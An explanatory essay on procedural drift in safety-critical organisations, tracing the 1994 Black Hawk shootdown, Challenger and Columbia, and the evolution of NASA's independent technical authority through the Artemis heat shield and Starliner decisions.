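# Independent technical authority and other structural remedies for procedural drift

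## What is procedural drift, and what would show that a remedy stops it?

Procedural drift happens when what people do gradually departs from the written procedure without anyone deciding to change the procedure. Researchers have described it in military aviation, spaceflight, oil and gas, nuclear power and hospitals, usually after an accident revealed it. Organisations tend to respond with reminders, retraining or discipline. Rather than relying on people to try harder, a structural remedy changes who decides, who pays, who checks, or what a task physically requires. Examples include using safety engineers whom the project does not pay and slipping known faults into an inspector's workload. The same problem arises where people must approve the output of AI systems, since approval can become a habit.

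### The 1994 shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi aircraft. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft from which controllers direct other aircraft, knew the helicopters were in the area but did not warn the pilots. An Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

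Scott Snook, in *Friendly Fire* (2000), called the mechanism behind the accident practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". For example, aircraft entering the zone were normally handed from the en-route controller to the zone controller. Helicopters usually stayed close to the border and soon came back, so two handovers seemed like wasted effort, and AWACS crews left them with the en-route controller. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, think this habit probably developed because it was more efficient; nobody had written a handover procedure for helicopters. It seemed safe until the day the helicopters flew deep into the zone. The zone controller did not know about the flight, and the en-route controller believed it was still near the border. The helicopters were also officially exempt from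 the rule that fighters must sweep the zone before anyone else enters, but no one had told the F-15 pilots about the exemption.

*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes Snook's cycle of drift in four phases. Designers write rules for the worst case, in which many groups depend closely on one another. Staff follow the rules at first, although an ordinary day rarely calls for all of them. Each group then drops the steps that seem unnecessary for its own work, and every uneventful day reinforces the shortened version. Failure comes when an unusual event makes the groups depend on one another again, because each knows its own shortcuts but assumes that the others still follow the rules. The usual response is to write tighter rules, which restarts the cycle.

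Analysts disagree about how much of the accident drift explains. Snook blamed the missing handover on a failed computer terminal that hampered communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues object that crews skipped the handover even when the controllers sat side by side. If they are right, the handover was missing from every normal mission, and bad luck that day had little to do with it.

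### O-ring erosion before Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the other standard term, normalization of deviance, in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. In this process, people come to accept a repeated departure from a standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. In Challenger's case, the departure was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals that were meant to keep hot gas inside the joints of the booster rockets.

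*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the record leading up to the Challenger launch. Engineers had found erosion on the primary O-rings after 14 of the 24 earlier flights, including nine of the last ten. NASA classed the seals as Criticality 1, meaning that their failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. That classification placed a constraint on launches, which managers repeatedly waived, citing earlier successful missions. The contractor, Thiokol, suggested treating the problem as closed. One booster manager later explained that erosion was "accepted and indeed expected", and so no longer an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. On the eve of the launch, the forecast was about −1 °C, and the engineers lacked the test data to judge the seals below 12 °C. Managers told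 those who objected that they would have to supply evidence.

NASA's managers dealt with the O-rings formally, through waivers, which are permissions to proceed when a requirement has not been met. The AWACS crews skipped handovers without asking anyone. A stricter waiver process could therefore have changed the Challenger decision, but it would not have affected the handovers.

### Why work moves towards the boundary

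Neither account assumes that anyone means harm, and Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, suggests why drift can happen without it. He describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit beyond which the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they do a job. Management pushes them away from economic failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures push towards the safety limit, so the variations steadily move work closer to it.

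Layers of protection can hide procedural drift. When a plant has several independent defences, breaching one has no visible effect, so whoever breached it learns nothing. How close that person is to causing a disaster then depends on which defences other people, perhaps in other departments, have already let lapse. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where designers, schedulers, cargo managers and crew had each economised in their own area and none could see the whole system.

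The evidence for procedural drift is thinner than the idea's popularity suggests. Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why "working to rule" serves as a form of strike. An investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will therefore find one, whether or not it contributed to the accident. Bisbey noted in 2014 that researchers had gathered all their information on practical drift after accidents. Accident reports leave out workplaces where practice drifted without causing an accident, or where it improved as it drifted. Sedlar and colleagues found 33 academic papers that met their criteria and judged the literature mostly conceptual. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer model that reproduces the migration in Rasmussen's account, which shows that the account is coherent but not how often real organisations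 behave that way.

### How little a run of successes proves

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight. If every flight carries the same risk *p* of disaster, independently of the others, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117. At 95% confidence, 24 successful flights therefore rule out only risks above about 12% a flight. A vehicle with a risk of 1 in 35 a flight would complete 24 flights without a disaster about half the time.

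For longer runs, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988 and the loss of Columbia in 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). That record is compatible with a risk of up to 3.4% a flight. The operation over Iraq had gone more than 1,000 days without a major accident, which by the same calculation is compatible with up to one accident about every eleven months.

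Even these limits are generous, because they assume that the risk stays constant. Erosion had appeared on five of the shuttle's first 14 flights and on nine of the next ten, so the early successes were weak evidence of how safe the shuttle was by 1986. Counting only successes and disasters also leaves out the most informative evidence, which here was the damaged seals.

### Why reminders and retraining leave the causes in place

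About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots in the same operation ignored repeated instructions to break off an intercept from the Airborne Command Element (ACE), an officer aboard the AWACS with authority to stop an engagement. At the next commanders' meeting, the director of operations told the F-15 representative that the ACE's word was final and that the written order was clear and pilots must follow it. The order also required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the ACE. On 14 April the F-15 pilots did not report their intercept to him, and they fired before he expected them to.

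GAO could not establish whether the F-15 wingman, who also commanded the squadron, had attended the meeting, although officials said that the fighter crews knew about the ruling. In this case, a clear reminder from the right person on the right subject failed within days, though one case cannot show that reminders never work. Nothing in the pilots' situation had changed in the meantime. No step in the firing sequence depended on the officer's answer, and commanders described an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots that may have encouraged haste.

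Rasmussen's model explains why a safety campaign fails. The campaign counters the pressures to save money and effort only while someone keeps it going, but those pressures are part of the work. Replacing people has a similar weakness. If everyone involved behaved much as theory would predict, as Snook concluded, their successors will face the same pressures and probably respond the same way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board added that fixing the faulty part and retraining the person responsible creates a further hazard, because people then believe the problem is solved.

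### Where structural remedies intervene

Structural remedies attack different links in the process. The table sorts them by link and gives an example of each from the two accidents.

| Link | Remedy | The weak point in 1986 or 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may approve a departure | Independent technical authority: people whom the programme neither manages nor funds set the requirements and grant or refuse waivers | Managers under pressure to launch also judged the O-ring risk acceptable |
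| Who looks | Outside or rotating reviewers; normal-operations monitoring, the systematic observation of routine work in which nothing has gone wrong | Experienced staff flew with each new AWACS crew to guide it, but that day one took a break in the galley and another went off to read and nap |
| When someone re-examines the rule | Revalidation: a scheduled check that a procedure is still correct and still describes the work | Commanders had not updated the operations plan since the mission changed in September 1991 |
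| What the task forces a person to do | Forcing functions, which block the next step until someone performs a check; planted errors, known faults that measure whether a reviewer catches them | A pilot could fire without an answer from the officer who had authority to stop him |
| What managers expect | Chronic unease: a lasting wariness about risk that does not fade when nothing goes wrong | Managers asked engineers to prove that a cold launch was unsafe |

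The staff who flew with new AWACS crews were a safeguard against drift. Commanders had foreseen that training in the United States would fall behind practice over Iraq, so they put experts on board to close the gap. By April 1994 that safeguard had also become a formality.

A sensible test of a remedy is whether someone with the authority to act learns of departures from procedure and then corrects either the practice or the rule. A good remedy would still leave room for some departures, because the people who write rules cannot foresee all local conditions and some shortcuts are improvements.

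### What counts as evidence

Evidence that a remedy works comes in five grades, from strongest to weakest:

- A randomised trial assigns people, shifts or sites to the remedy by chance, so that only luck separates the groups in other respects.
- In a natural experiment, some outside event or rule gives the remedy to some groups and withholds it from others, for reasons unrelated to how safe they already were.
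- A before-and-after comparison measures the same organisation twice. Anything else that changed in between could explain the difference.
- A long record without a comparison group may show decades with few accidents, but it leaves open what would have happened without the remedy.
- A single case can show that a remedy is able to fail, or that it once stopped something dangerous. It cannot show how often either happens.

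For most of the remedies in the table, a trial that counted disasters would be impractical because disasters are too rare. NASA lost two shuttles in the 113 flights through Columbia's last. If the true risk was 1 in 50 and a reform halved it, a researcher would need about 2,300 flights before the reform and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance.

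Before-and-after comparisons have a further bias, because organisations usually reform just after an accident, which puts the accident in the "before" period. If each flight carries a 1 in 50 risk of disaster, the next 25 flights would all be safe about 60% of the time even if the reform were useless. Organisations also tend to make many changes at once. After the shootdown, the US military took hundreds of corrective actions, from recertifying every AWACS crew to fitting the helicopters with radios that could reach the fighters. Had no similar accident followed, nobody could have said which of these actions was responsible.

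Researchers therefore measure proxies, events common enough to count, such as errors a checker detects or departures an observer records. A proxy is useful only if it rises and falls with the risk, and some move in the opposite direction. Sedlar and colleagues describe an analysis of shuttle missions in which anomaly reports declined before both the Challenger and the Columbia disasters. According to the analysis, the likely reason was that staff had stopped regarding familiar faults as anomalies, rather than that engineers had fixed them. Counts that depend on what staff consider worth reporting can improve while safety gets worse. Planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenter knows how many there were to find.

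## How was NASA's independent technical authority meant to work?

NASA created its independent technical authority (ITA) after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of foam insulation from the external fuel tank struck and damaged one of Columbia's wings. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The ITA moved decisions about waivers from shuttle managers to engineers whom the shuttle programme neither managed nor paid. Within about two years, NASA had begun to replace the ITA with a different arrangement, which still exists in revised form.

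### What the Columbia board found

The shuttle's specification ruled out significant debris from the tank. But on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which images existed. Over the years, NASA and its contractors came to treat foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work to finish before the next flight.

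After a large piece of foam came off in 1983, the programme recorded an in-flight anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, although the flight-readiness documents contained nothing about correcting the foam loss. In October 2002 another large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers assigned a lower-status "action" instead of an anomaly and cleared the next shuttle to fly. While Columbia was in orbit three months later, the head of the mission management team looked up the rationale for that decision and called it "lousy" in an email.

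Shuttle managers could make these decisions because the programme controlled cost, schedule, safety, technical requirements and waivers. The board counted 4,222 items whose failure would mean the loss of the orbiter and crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Safety staff were in a weak position to object because programmes "bought" their services from NASA's field centres. One safety chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at the same time, and was expected to assess his own activities independently.

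The commission that investigated Challenger had recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but withheld that authority, and each human spaceflight centre kept its own safety organisation under the centre's director.

### What the board recommended

In recommendation R7.5-1, the board called for a Technical Engineering Authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. It listed eight minimum duties:

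- develop and maintain technical standards for every shuttle project
- act as the only body that can waive those standards
- analyse trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise
- own the systems for failure analysis and hazard reporting
- analyse hazards across the shuttle as a whole
- decide what counts as an anomaly
- verify independently that the shuttle is ready to launch
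- approve the terms for recertifying the ageing shuttle fleet

The technical authority's power to define anomalies mattered as much as its power over waivers. After the foam strike in October 2002, managers kept flying by classifying the strike as less serious than an anomaly, and control over waivers alone would not have prevented that.

The board wanted the authority to be funded directly by headquarters and to have no connection to schedule or programme cost. It reasoned that programme managers are bound to be sensitive to deadlines and budgets, so someone else should be responsible for the requirements. It had seen this separation in the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes. A companion recommendation, R7.5-2, would have given the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct control of the shuttle's safety organisation.

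The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) required NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before the next flight and called for yearly reports to Congress. The board expected the agency's energy after the accident to "inevitably dissipate over time" and warned that the reforms would meet resistance.

### The warrant system

According to SpaceNews, NASA chose Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral who had managed the design and purchase of nuclear submarines, to set up the ITA. Under a policy directive, NPD 1240.4, the Administrator, who heads NASA, delegated technical authority to the Chief Engineer, who delegated it to individual experts called technical warrant holders. Each warrant belonged to a named person and did not pass to that person's successor.

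Some warrants covered a system, such as the orbiter or the shuttle's propulsion, and others covered a discipline across the whole agency, such as thermal analysis. Warrant holders set the technical requirements in their area and approved or refused departures from them. They could not report to a programme manager, and a pool of headquarters money paid for their work. On questions of human safety, their authority equalled the programme manager's, while the manager kept control of cost and schedule.

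Warrant holders could not examine everything themselves, so they recruited "trusted agents", engineers around the agency who collected and analysed data for them. Agents charged the headquarters pool only for the hours they spent on warrant work. The rest of the time they did ordinary engineering jobs, which could include work on projects. Warrant holders therefore had help from people who knew the hardware well, but the agents who gathered the facts were probably less independent than the warrant holders who made the decisions.

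To see how a waiver worked, suppose that a NASA standard requires a tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and a tank for the orbiter can withstand only 1.4 times. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow NASA's rules:

1. The programme asks the warrant holder for the orbiter to waive the standard.
2. The warrant holder consults the relevant discipline warrant holder, and trusted agents collect and analyse the test data.
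3. The warrant holder checks the hazard analysis and compares alternatives, such as a stronger tank or a lower working pressure.
4. The warrant holder grants or refuses the waiver. If the programme manager disagrees, the dispute goes to headquarters.
5. Before launch, the warrant holder reports a position on the requirement to the flight readiness review, and the Chief Engineer decides whether to sign the flight readiness certificate.

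Government Executive's *Risky Business* described the system at work in spring 2005, as NASA prepared for its first shuttle flight since the accident. Rex Geveden, the Chief Engineer, had delegated his authority to 44 people, who could make decisions without his consent. The shuttle could not fly, however, unless Geveden himself signed the certificate. About 300 waiver requests were still waiting for Geveden or one of 29 shuttle experts. Officials publicly praised the new reviewers, but some people at NASA complained privately about how long the reviews were taking.

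### The redesign of 2006 and 2007

Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, kept the principle of separate technical authority but dropped the warrants. After the first shuttle flight that summer, he and the Chief Engineer began moving the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's centres. Senior experts called technical fellows took over some of the discipline warrant holders' work, such as maintaining standards, but could not refuse waivers.

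NASA argued mainly that the change made responsibility clearer. The warrant holders had formed a network alongside the normal chain of command. Under the new plan, the departments that did the engineering would also own the requirements for their disciplines. Griffin told executives in 2006 that some staff on the institutional side, which runs the centres and sets agency standards, wrongly believed that they owned every requirement, including a mission's performance targets. Before a flight, he wanted the technical authority to certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager to certify that the programme had met them, and the safety organisation to certify that the manager had complied.

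The new arrangement became binding in 2007 through procedural requirement NPR 7120.5D. It divided technical authority into three branches: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. In *A Look Under the Hood of NPR 7120.5D*, Blythe, an official in the Chief Engineer's office, summed up its golden rule as "projects don't check their own work". Blythe also explained that NASA had to bring its project rules into line with a governance model it had adopted in 2005.

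NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain what would now happen to the request about the tank. The project submits it through the project chief engineer, who holds delegated authority and whose funding does not come from the project. The engineer makes sure the request reaches the organisation that set the standard, and consults the centre's specialists so that the answer reflects more than one person's opinion. The decision is binding, so the project must accept it, appeal to a higher level or withdraw the request.

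The redesign had clear advantages. A whole engineering department now backed any refusal, and the rules covered all of NASA's spaceflight projects, including robotic missions that posed no risk to a crew. But the redesign also weakened the separation the board had asked for, in three ways.

The technical authority lost control of some requirements. NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a set of training slides, distinguishes agency and centre standards from "derived" requirements, which a programme or project sets for itself. If the standard for a tank was 1.5 and the project had chosen a stricter 1.75, it could go back to 1.5 without the technical authority's approval, but would need approval to go below that. This seems reasonable for a tank, but the same rules would probably have let the shuttle programme waive the rule against shedding foam, because that rule was in the shuttle's own specification,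 provided that the waiver broke no higher standard. The warrant system would have required a warrant holder to agree.

The chain of authority also ran mostly through centre directors, as safety oversight had after Challenger. These directors had a stake in the programmes' success. According to Eos' *NASA announces realignment toward human spaceflight*, centres had to compete for money that belonged to NASA's mission directorates, at least until a reorganisation in 2026. Separate funding protected the individual engineer from the project but did not remove the director's interest in winning work. NASA bypassed centre directors for multi-centre programmes, partly because a director might favour their own centre in a dispute with another.

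NASA allowed a project's chief engineer to also serve as its systems engineering manager. That person would hold technical authority over the project while helping to run it, and the project manager had to agree to the appointment. NASA recognised the conflict and added restrictions. The agency's Chief Engineer had to approve each case, and a second engineer without a dual role had to agree to any change in requirements set at that level. No one with both jobs could receive the power to waive agency or centre standards.

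### Formal dissent

Where a programme controls a requirement, an engineer who disagrees with the programme's decision can file a formal dissent. During Columbia's last flight, engineers at two centres wrote emails expressing deep concern about the foam strike, but these never reached the mission management team. The 2007 rules gave such engineers a defined process for raising their concerns with higher levels of management.

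A member of a NASA project board has three options: agree, disagree but support the decision, or raise a Dissenting Opinion. To raise one, the dissenter must believe that the decision should change for the good of the agency and that the matter deserves higher management's attention, and must specifically ask for the dissent to be recorded. The dispute then goes up one level at a time on both the programme and technical sides, as far as the Administrator if necessary. Any team member can use the process, and Blythe writes that there should be no retribution.

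A manager who thinks it best for the project may "proceed at risk" while the dispute continues, after informing the next level of management on both sides. In principle, then, work can continue despite a dissent unless someone higher up stops it. A refused waiver does stop the work, unless someone higher up reverses the refusal. In an extreme case, the head of safety and mission assurance can suspend an operation. NASA told its staff that the new process did not reduce this power.

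### The 2018 review

In February 2017 NASA began an internal review of whether technical authority still met the intent of the Columbia board. The review team first recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority. Senior managers considered the results in April 2018. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that they left the scope unchanged after comments from across the agency, and that they also kept independent funding.

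Managers were more cautious about making the centres alike. The team proposed to "standardise" technical authority, but managers decided to "clarify" roles and update documents instead. The team also suggested guidelines on when to turn an ordinary disagreement into a formal dissent. Managers chose instead to publicise the existing route for dissent and shorten it where appropriate.

Along with the funding decision, managers asked the chief financial officer to identify the minimum group of technical authorities that needed independent funding, and to look for gaps. Fifteen years after R7.5-1, NASA apparently had no common definition of that minimum. The financial officer also had to update documents on funding sources to match existing practice. Such an update can correct an outdated rule, but it can also make drift official. By September, the review had found a funding risk to the health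 and medical branch, and NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) called for measures to deal with it.

### The arrangement in 2026

The three branches remain under a later version of the rules, NPR 7120.5F. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer Functions*, authority now passes from the Administrator to the associate administrator, then to the heads of the three branches, and then to the centre directors. In 2007 it passed directly from the Administrator to the branch heads.

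NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, raised concerns about technical authority in their 2025 annual report. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel wanted assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. The panel worried that staff departures, leadership changes and uncertain budgets would weaken NASA's oversight of its commercial partners.

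A few months later, on 22 May, NASA (2026) announced that Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, would also serve as Chief Engineer. Centre directors continued to report to him, while the mission directorates now reported directly to the Administrator, Jared Isaacman. NASA said the change would protect continuity and autonomy in engineering decisions.

The new structure could strengthen independence in some ways. The programme and engineering chains now meet only at the Administrator, much as Griffin wanted in 2006. Isaacman also promised centres enough money to maintain their basic capabilities whatever missions they work on, which should make their directors less dependent on programmes.

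However, Kshatriya's double role creates a problem. Under the 2007 rules, the associate administrator decided whether a programme could move to its next phase. If that is still true, Kshatriya both approves programmes and leads the engineers who may object to them. Combining the posts also removes a level of appeal, because an engineer who disagrees with the Chief Engineer can no longer appeal to a separate associate administrator. The astronaut Christina Koch has been Kshatriya's acting deputy chief engineer since 1 November, an appointment NASA (2026) announced in October.

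## Has technical authority changed NASA's decisions?

NASA's technical authorities have raised serious objections with the agency's leaders, but there are few public cases in which an objection clearly changed what NASA did. In 2006 NASA launched a shuttle even though its Chief Engineer and safety chief voted against launching. In 2024 it brought a faulty capsule home without its crew, after accepting the risk of thruster problems before launch.

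### A forecast from 2005

While the warrant system was new, NASA asked MIT researchers to help assess it. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) built a computer model in which each quantity changes over time in response to the others. Its nine linked parts covered such things as launch rates, safety staffing, the ageing of the shuttles and the ITA itself. The ITA programme paid for part of the work.

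One feedback loop in the model works through complacency. When safety work succeeds, the programme looks safe, so managers move money and attention elsewhere. Accidents may not follow for years, so the cuts seem harmless and managers make more of them. Another loop works through reputation. A respected authority attracts excellent engineers, whose work earns it more respect, but an authority that loses respect can struggle to attract them and lose still more.

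The researchers ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the ITA's settings by up to 30% either way. In more than 75% of the runs, the ITA kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness peaked early, slipped as people came to see safety as a solved problem, then levelled off. In the other runs, the ITA's credibility rose quickly and collapsed. Accidents then brought money back into safety work, but the ITA had lost too much credibility to use it. Its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

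The 75% is the share of runs in which the researchers' own assumptions led to a good result, so it is not an estimate of the ITA's chance of success. The more useful finding is that the same design could last or collapse depending on moderate differences in resources, staff and support.

The model also showed how the trusted agents' duties to both projects and warrant holders could create a bottleneck. When incidents increased, the agents could at first keep up by working faster. Beyond a certain load, they cut corners, their fixes became less effective, and the backlog grew even faster.

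In the simulations, waivers accumulated only once risk was already rising steeply, so they gave a late warning. The number of incidents under investigation changed earlier, although it can mislead if engineers do not report problems. Dulac and colleagues thought one of the most promising early signs was whether the authority could still recruit the best people.

*Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), a follow-up for NASA's exploration programme, drew on interviews with 44 employees. In its model, giving safety staff strong influence greatly improved safety while adding slightly to cost and completion time. Enforcing schedules too aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2% but did a lot of harm to safety. If real programmes behave like this, managers who override engineers to save time save very little. Neither study could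 test whether they do, and NASA began replacing the warrant system before anyone could see which of the two simulated outcomes it would follow.

### The launch of STS-121

STS-121 was the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. On the first, in July 2005, the fuel tank again shed a large piece of foam, and NASA removed the section it came from. Engineers still worried about the ice-frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that keep ice from forming on brackets outside the tank. At the flight readiness review in June 2006, the Chief Engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety and mission assurance, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching until NASA had redesigned the ramps.

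Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch anyway. He accepted that the ramps might shed foam, but argued that this endangered the shuttle more than its crew. The astronauts could inspect the heat shield in orbit and, if they found serious damage, wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. Griffin was also concerned about the schedule, because the station was unfinished, NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and a delay would have squeezed the remaining flights into less time. Scolese and O'Connor agreed that the crew could return safely, and said publicly that NASA was taking the risk knowingly.

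Discovery launched on 4 July, lost only small amounts of foam and landed safely on 17 July. NASA later redesigned the ramps.

This was a better process than the one before Challenger. The objection reached the top of the agency, and the Administrator had to defend his decision in public. But the objectors' votes were only advisory. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to verify launch readiness independently, yet the shuttle flew even though the two most senior people in that role had opposed the launch. Griffin's defenders can reply that somebody has to weigh technical risk against everything else, and that the Administrator is the right person to do it.

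### What 22 safe flights can show

The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia, from 2005 until it retired in 2011, and none ended in disaster. This is not strong evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (1 − 2/113)^22, or about 67.5%.

If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance would have been about 82%. The two figures are so close that the record is only weak evidence that the reforms halved the risk. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the reforms had halved the risk or done nothing should have raised the probability of halving only to about 55%.

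Even a clear improvement would have had several possible causes. After Columbia, NASA also changed the foam on the tank, inspected the heat shield in orbit and prepared rescue flights.

Counting refused waivers would be more direct, but a project that expects a refusal may fix the fault and never ask for the waiver. Both an effective authority and a timid one might therefore refuse very few. Individual decisions are the best available evidence, although the public mostly hears about the contentious ones.

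### The Artemis heat shield

Orion is the crew capsule for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. It returned from its first lunar flight, the uncrewed Artemis I, in December 2022. Its heat shield had lost more charred material than engineers expected. They eventually concluded that gas trapped in the material had built up pressure and cracked it.

According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), NASA appointed an independent review team in April 2024 and had found the probable cause by October. In December it announced that the crewed Artemis II flight would use the existing shield but follow a different path through the atmosphere, and that later capsules would get a modified shield. The panel had not yet examined the engineering behind this decision. The review team's chair also sat on the panel, though in a separate capacity, so the two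 outside checks were not entirely independent of each other.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield specialist, publicly opposed the plan, arguing that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it. In January 2026 the new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited Camarda and other outside experts to question NASA's engineers, and then kept the plan.

Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026 and brought its crew home. Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, calls it a huge success. But one safe flight is weak evidence about the risk, because at 95% confidence it rules out only a failure risk above 95%. It also does not answer Camarda's complaint, which was about how well NASA understood the danger.

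NASA handled the heat shield problem better than the O-ring problem. It waited to fly the capsule again until it had identified a probable cause and changed the re-entry. It is less clear how much technical authority contributed, since the most prominent objection came from a former employee.

### How NASA accepted Starliner's faults

Boeing built the Starliner capsule for NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which pays companies to carry astronauts to the space station. SpaceX's Dragon capsule has carried them since 2020. NASA wanted a second provider so that a problem with one vehicle would not leave the agency without transport.

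Starliner had thruster trouble from the start. On its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a timing error led the capsule to fire its thrusters too much, and ten of them failed. The capsule never reached the station. During a countdown in August 2021, 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut. Three more thrusters failed on the second uncrewed flight, in May 2022 (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Isaacman later said that investigators had often stopped before reaching the real cause and either applied a fix or accepted the fault as an "unexplained anomaly".

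Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might run at higher temperatures than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators whom NASA later appointed found that it had done so without resolving the heat problem and had misjudged how serious the problem was. As with the O-rings, managers carried a known fault from one flight to the next without understanding it.

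NASA bought Starliner's flights as a service at a fixed price and took what the investigators called a "hands-off approach", which left it without enough data to judge the vehicle properly. This weakens technical authority, because an engineer can refuse a waiver only after learning that the vehicle does not meet a requirement. For example, NASA required the propulsion system to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two failures. Starliner's design had fallen short of this since early development, but nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch, according to investigation findings published by SpaceQ (2026).

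A formal waiver did not guarantee careful scrutiny either. NASA waived a separate requirement on how many failures the crew module's thrusters had to tolerate, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not establish how NASA had reached that decision.

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew flew by hand while the team recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked.

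### The decision to bring the capsule home empty

Wilmore and Williams had expected to stay for a little over a week. Engineers spent about two months testing thrusters and analysing data, but still could not quantify the chance of further failures. NASA decided to send Starliner home without them. It landed safely in September, but another thruster, in the crew module, failed on the way down. The investigators concluded that if the one remaining thruster for that axis had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Dragon in March 2025.

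NASA made the cautious choice against strong pressure to show that Starliner worked, so this looks like a success for dissent. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which observed some of the meetings, took that view in its report for 2024. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said at the time that the decision was unanimous and the meetings tense rather than heated, as The Space Review reported. Later accounts were much harsher:

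| Issue | The panel's report for 2024 | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | NASA presumed that there was a risk and demanded proof of safety | Some staff felt they had to prove that the capsule was unsafe (The Space Review) |
| Dissent | Technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" | Leaders seemed dismissive of dissenting views (SpaceQ) |
| Senior leaders | The Administrator and his deputies stayed closely involved | Senior leaders did too little to refocus teams on safety (NASASpaceflight) |
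| Who decided | The roles of a Boeing-led team and a NASA board were unclear | For months it was often unclear who the real decision-maker was |

The last finding comes from Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, who described the confusion at a December 2025 meeting, according to SpaceNews' *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans*.

The harsher findings rest on better evidence about how ordinary staff experienced the debate. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Some described yelling in meetings, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) mentions people berating safety engineers while their microphones were muted. Isaacman's criticism of senior leaders deserves a little more caution, because he was judging his predecessors.

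The two accounts can both be true, because dissenters can feel dismissed for weeks and still get the outcome they wanted. The panel pointed out that these dissenters also had an unusual advantage, since another spacecraft could bring the crew home and docking had already completed the parts of the test that needed people aboard. Rejecting a crewed return therefore caused relatively little disruption. Before the launch, refusing to accept the thruster risk would have meant another long delay to a programme already years behind, and NASA accepted the risk. This suggests that technical authority works best when a safe alternative is ready, though two decisions about one capsule cannot establish it.

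### A mishap that nobody declared

NASA's most serious category of accident, a Type A mishap, covers deaths, damage above $2 million and unexpected departures from controlled flight. Starliner's costs were about 100 times the financial threshold. NASA declared a "high-visibility close call" after the uncrewed 2019 flight, but declared neither a close call nor a mishap after the crewed flight. Isaacman attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation.

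Declaring a mishap soon after Starliner docked would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Instead, the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself, and NASA did not appoint an independent team until February 2025. The team finished in November, and NASA published its report and declared a Type A mishap in February 2026.

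The case resembles one from October 2002, when shuttle managers downgraded the foam strike. More than 20 years after the Columbia board asked for an independent authority to define anomalies, a programme's reputation could still affect how NASA classified its failures.

### The panel's change of emphasis

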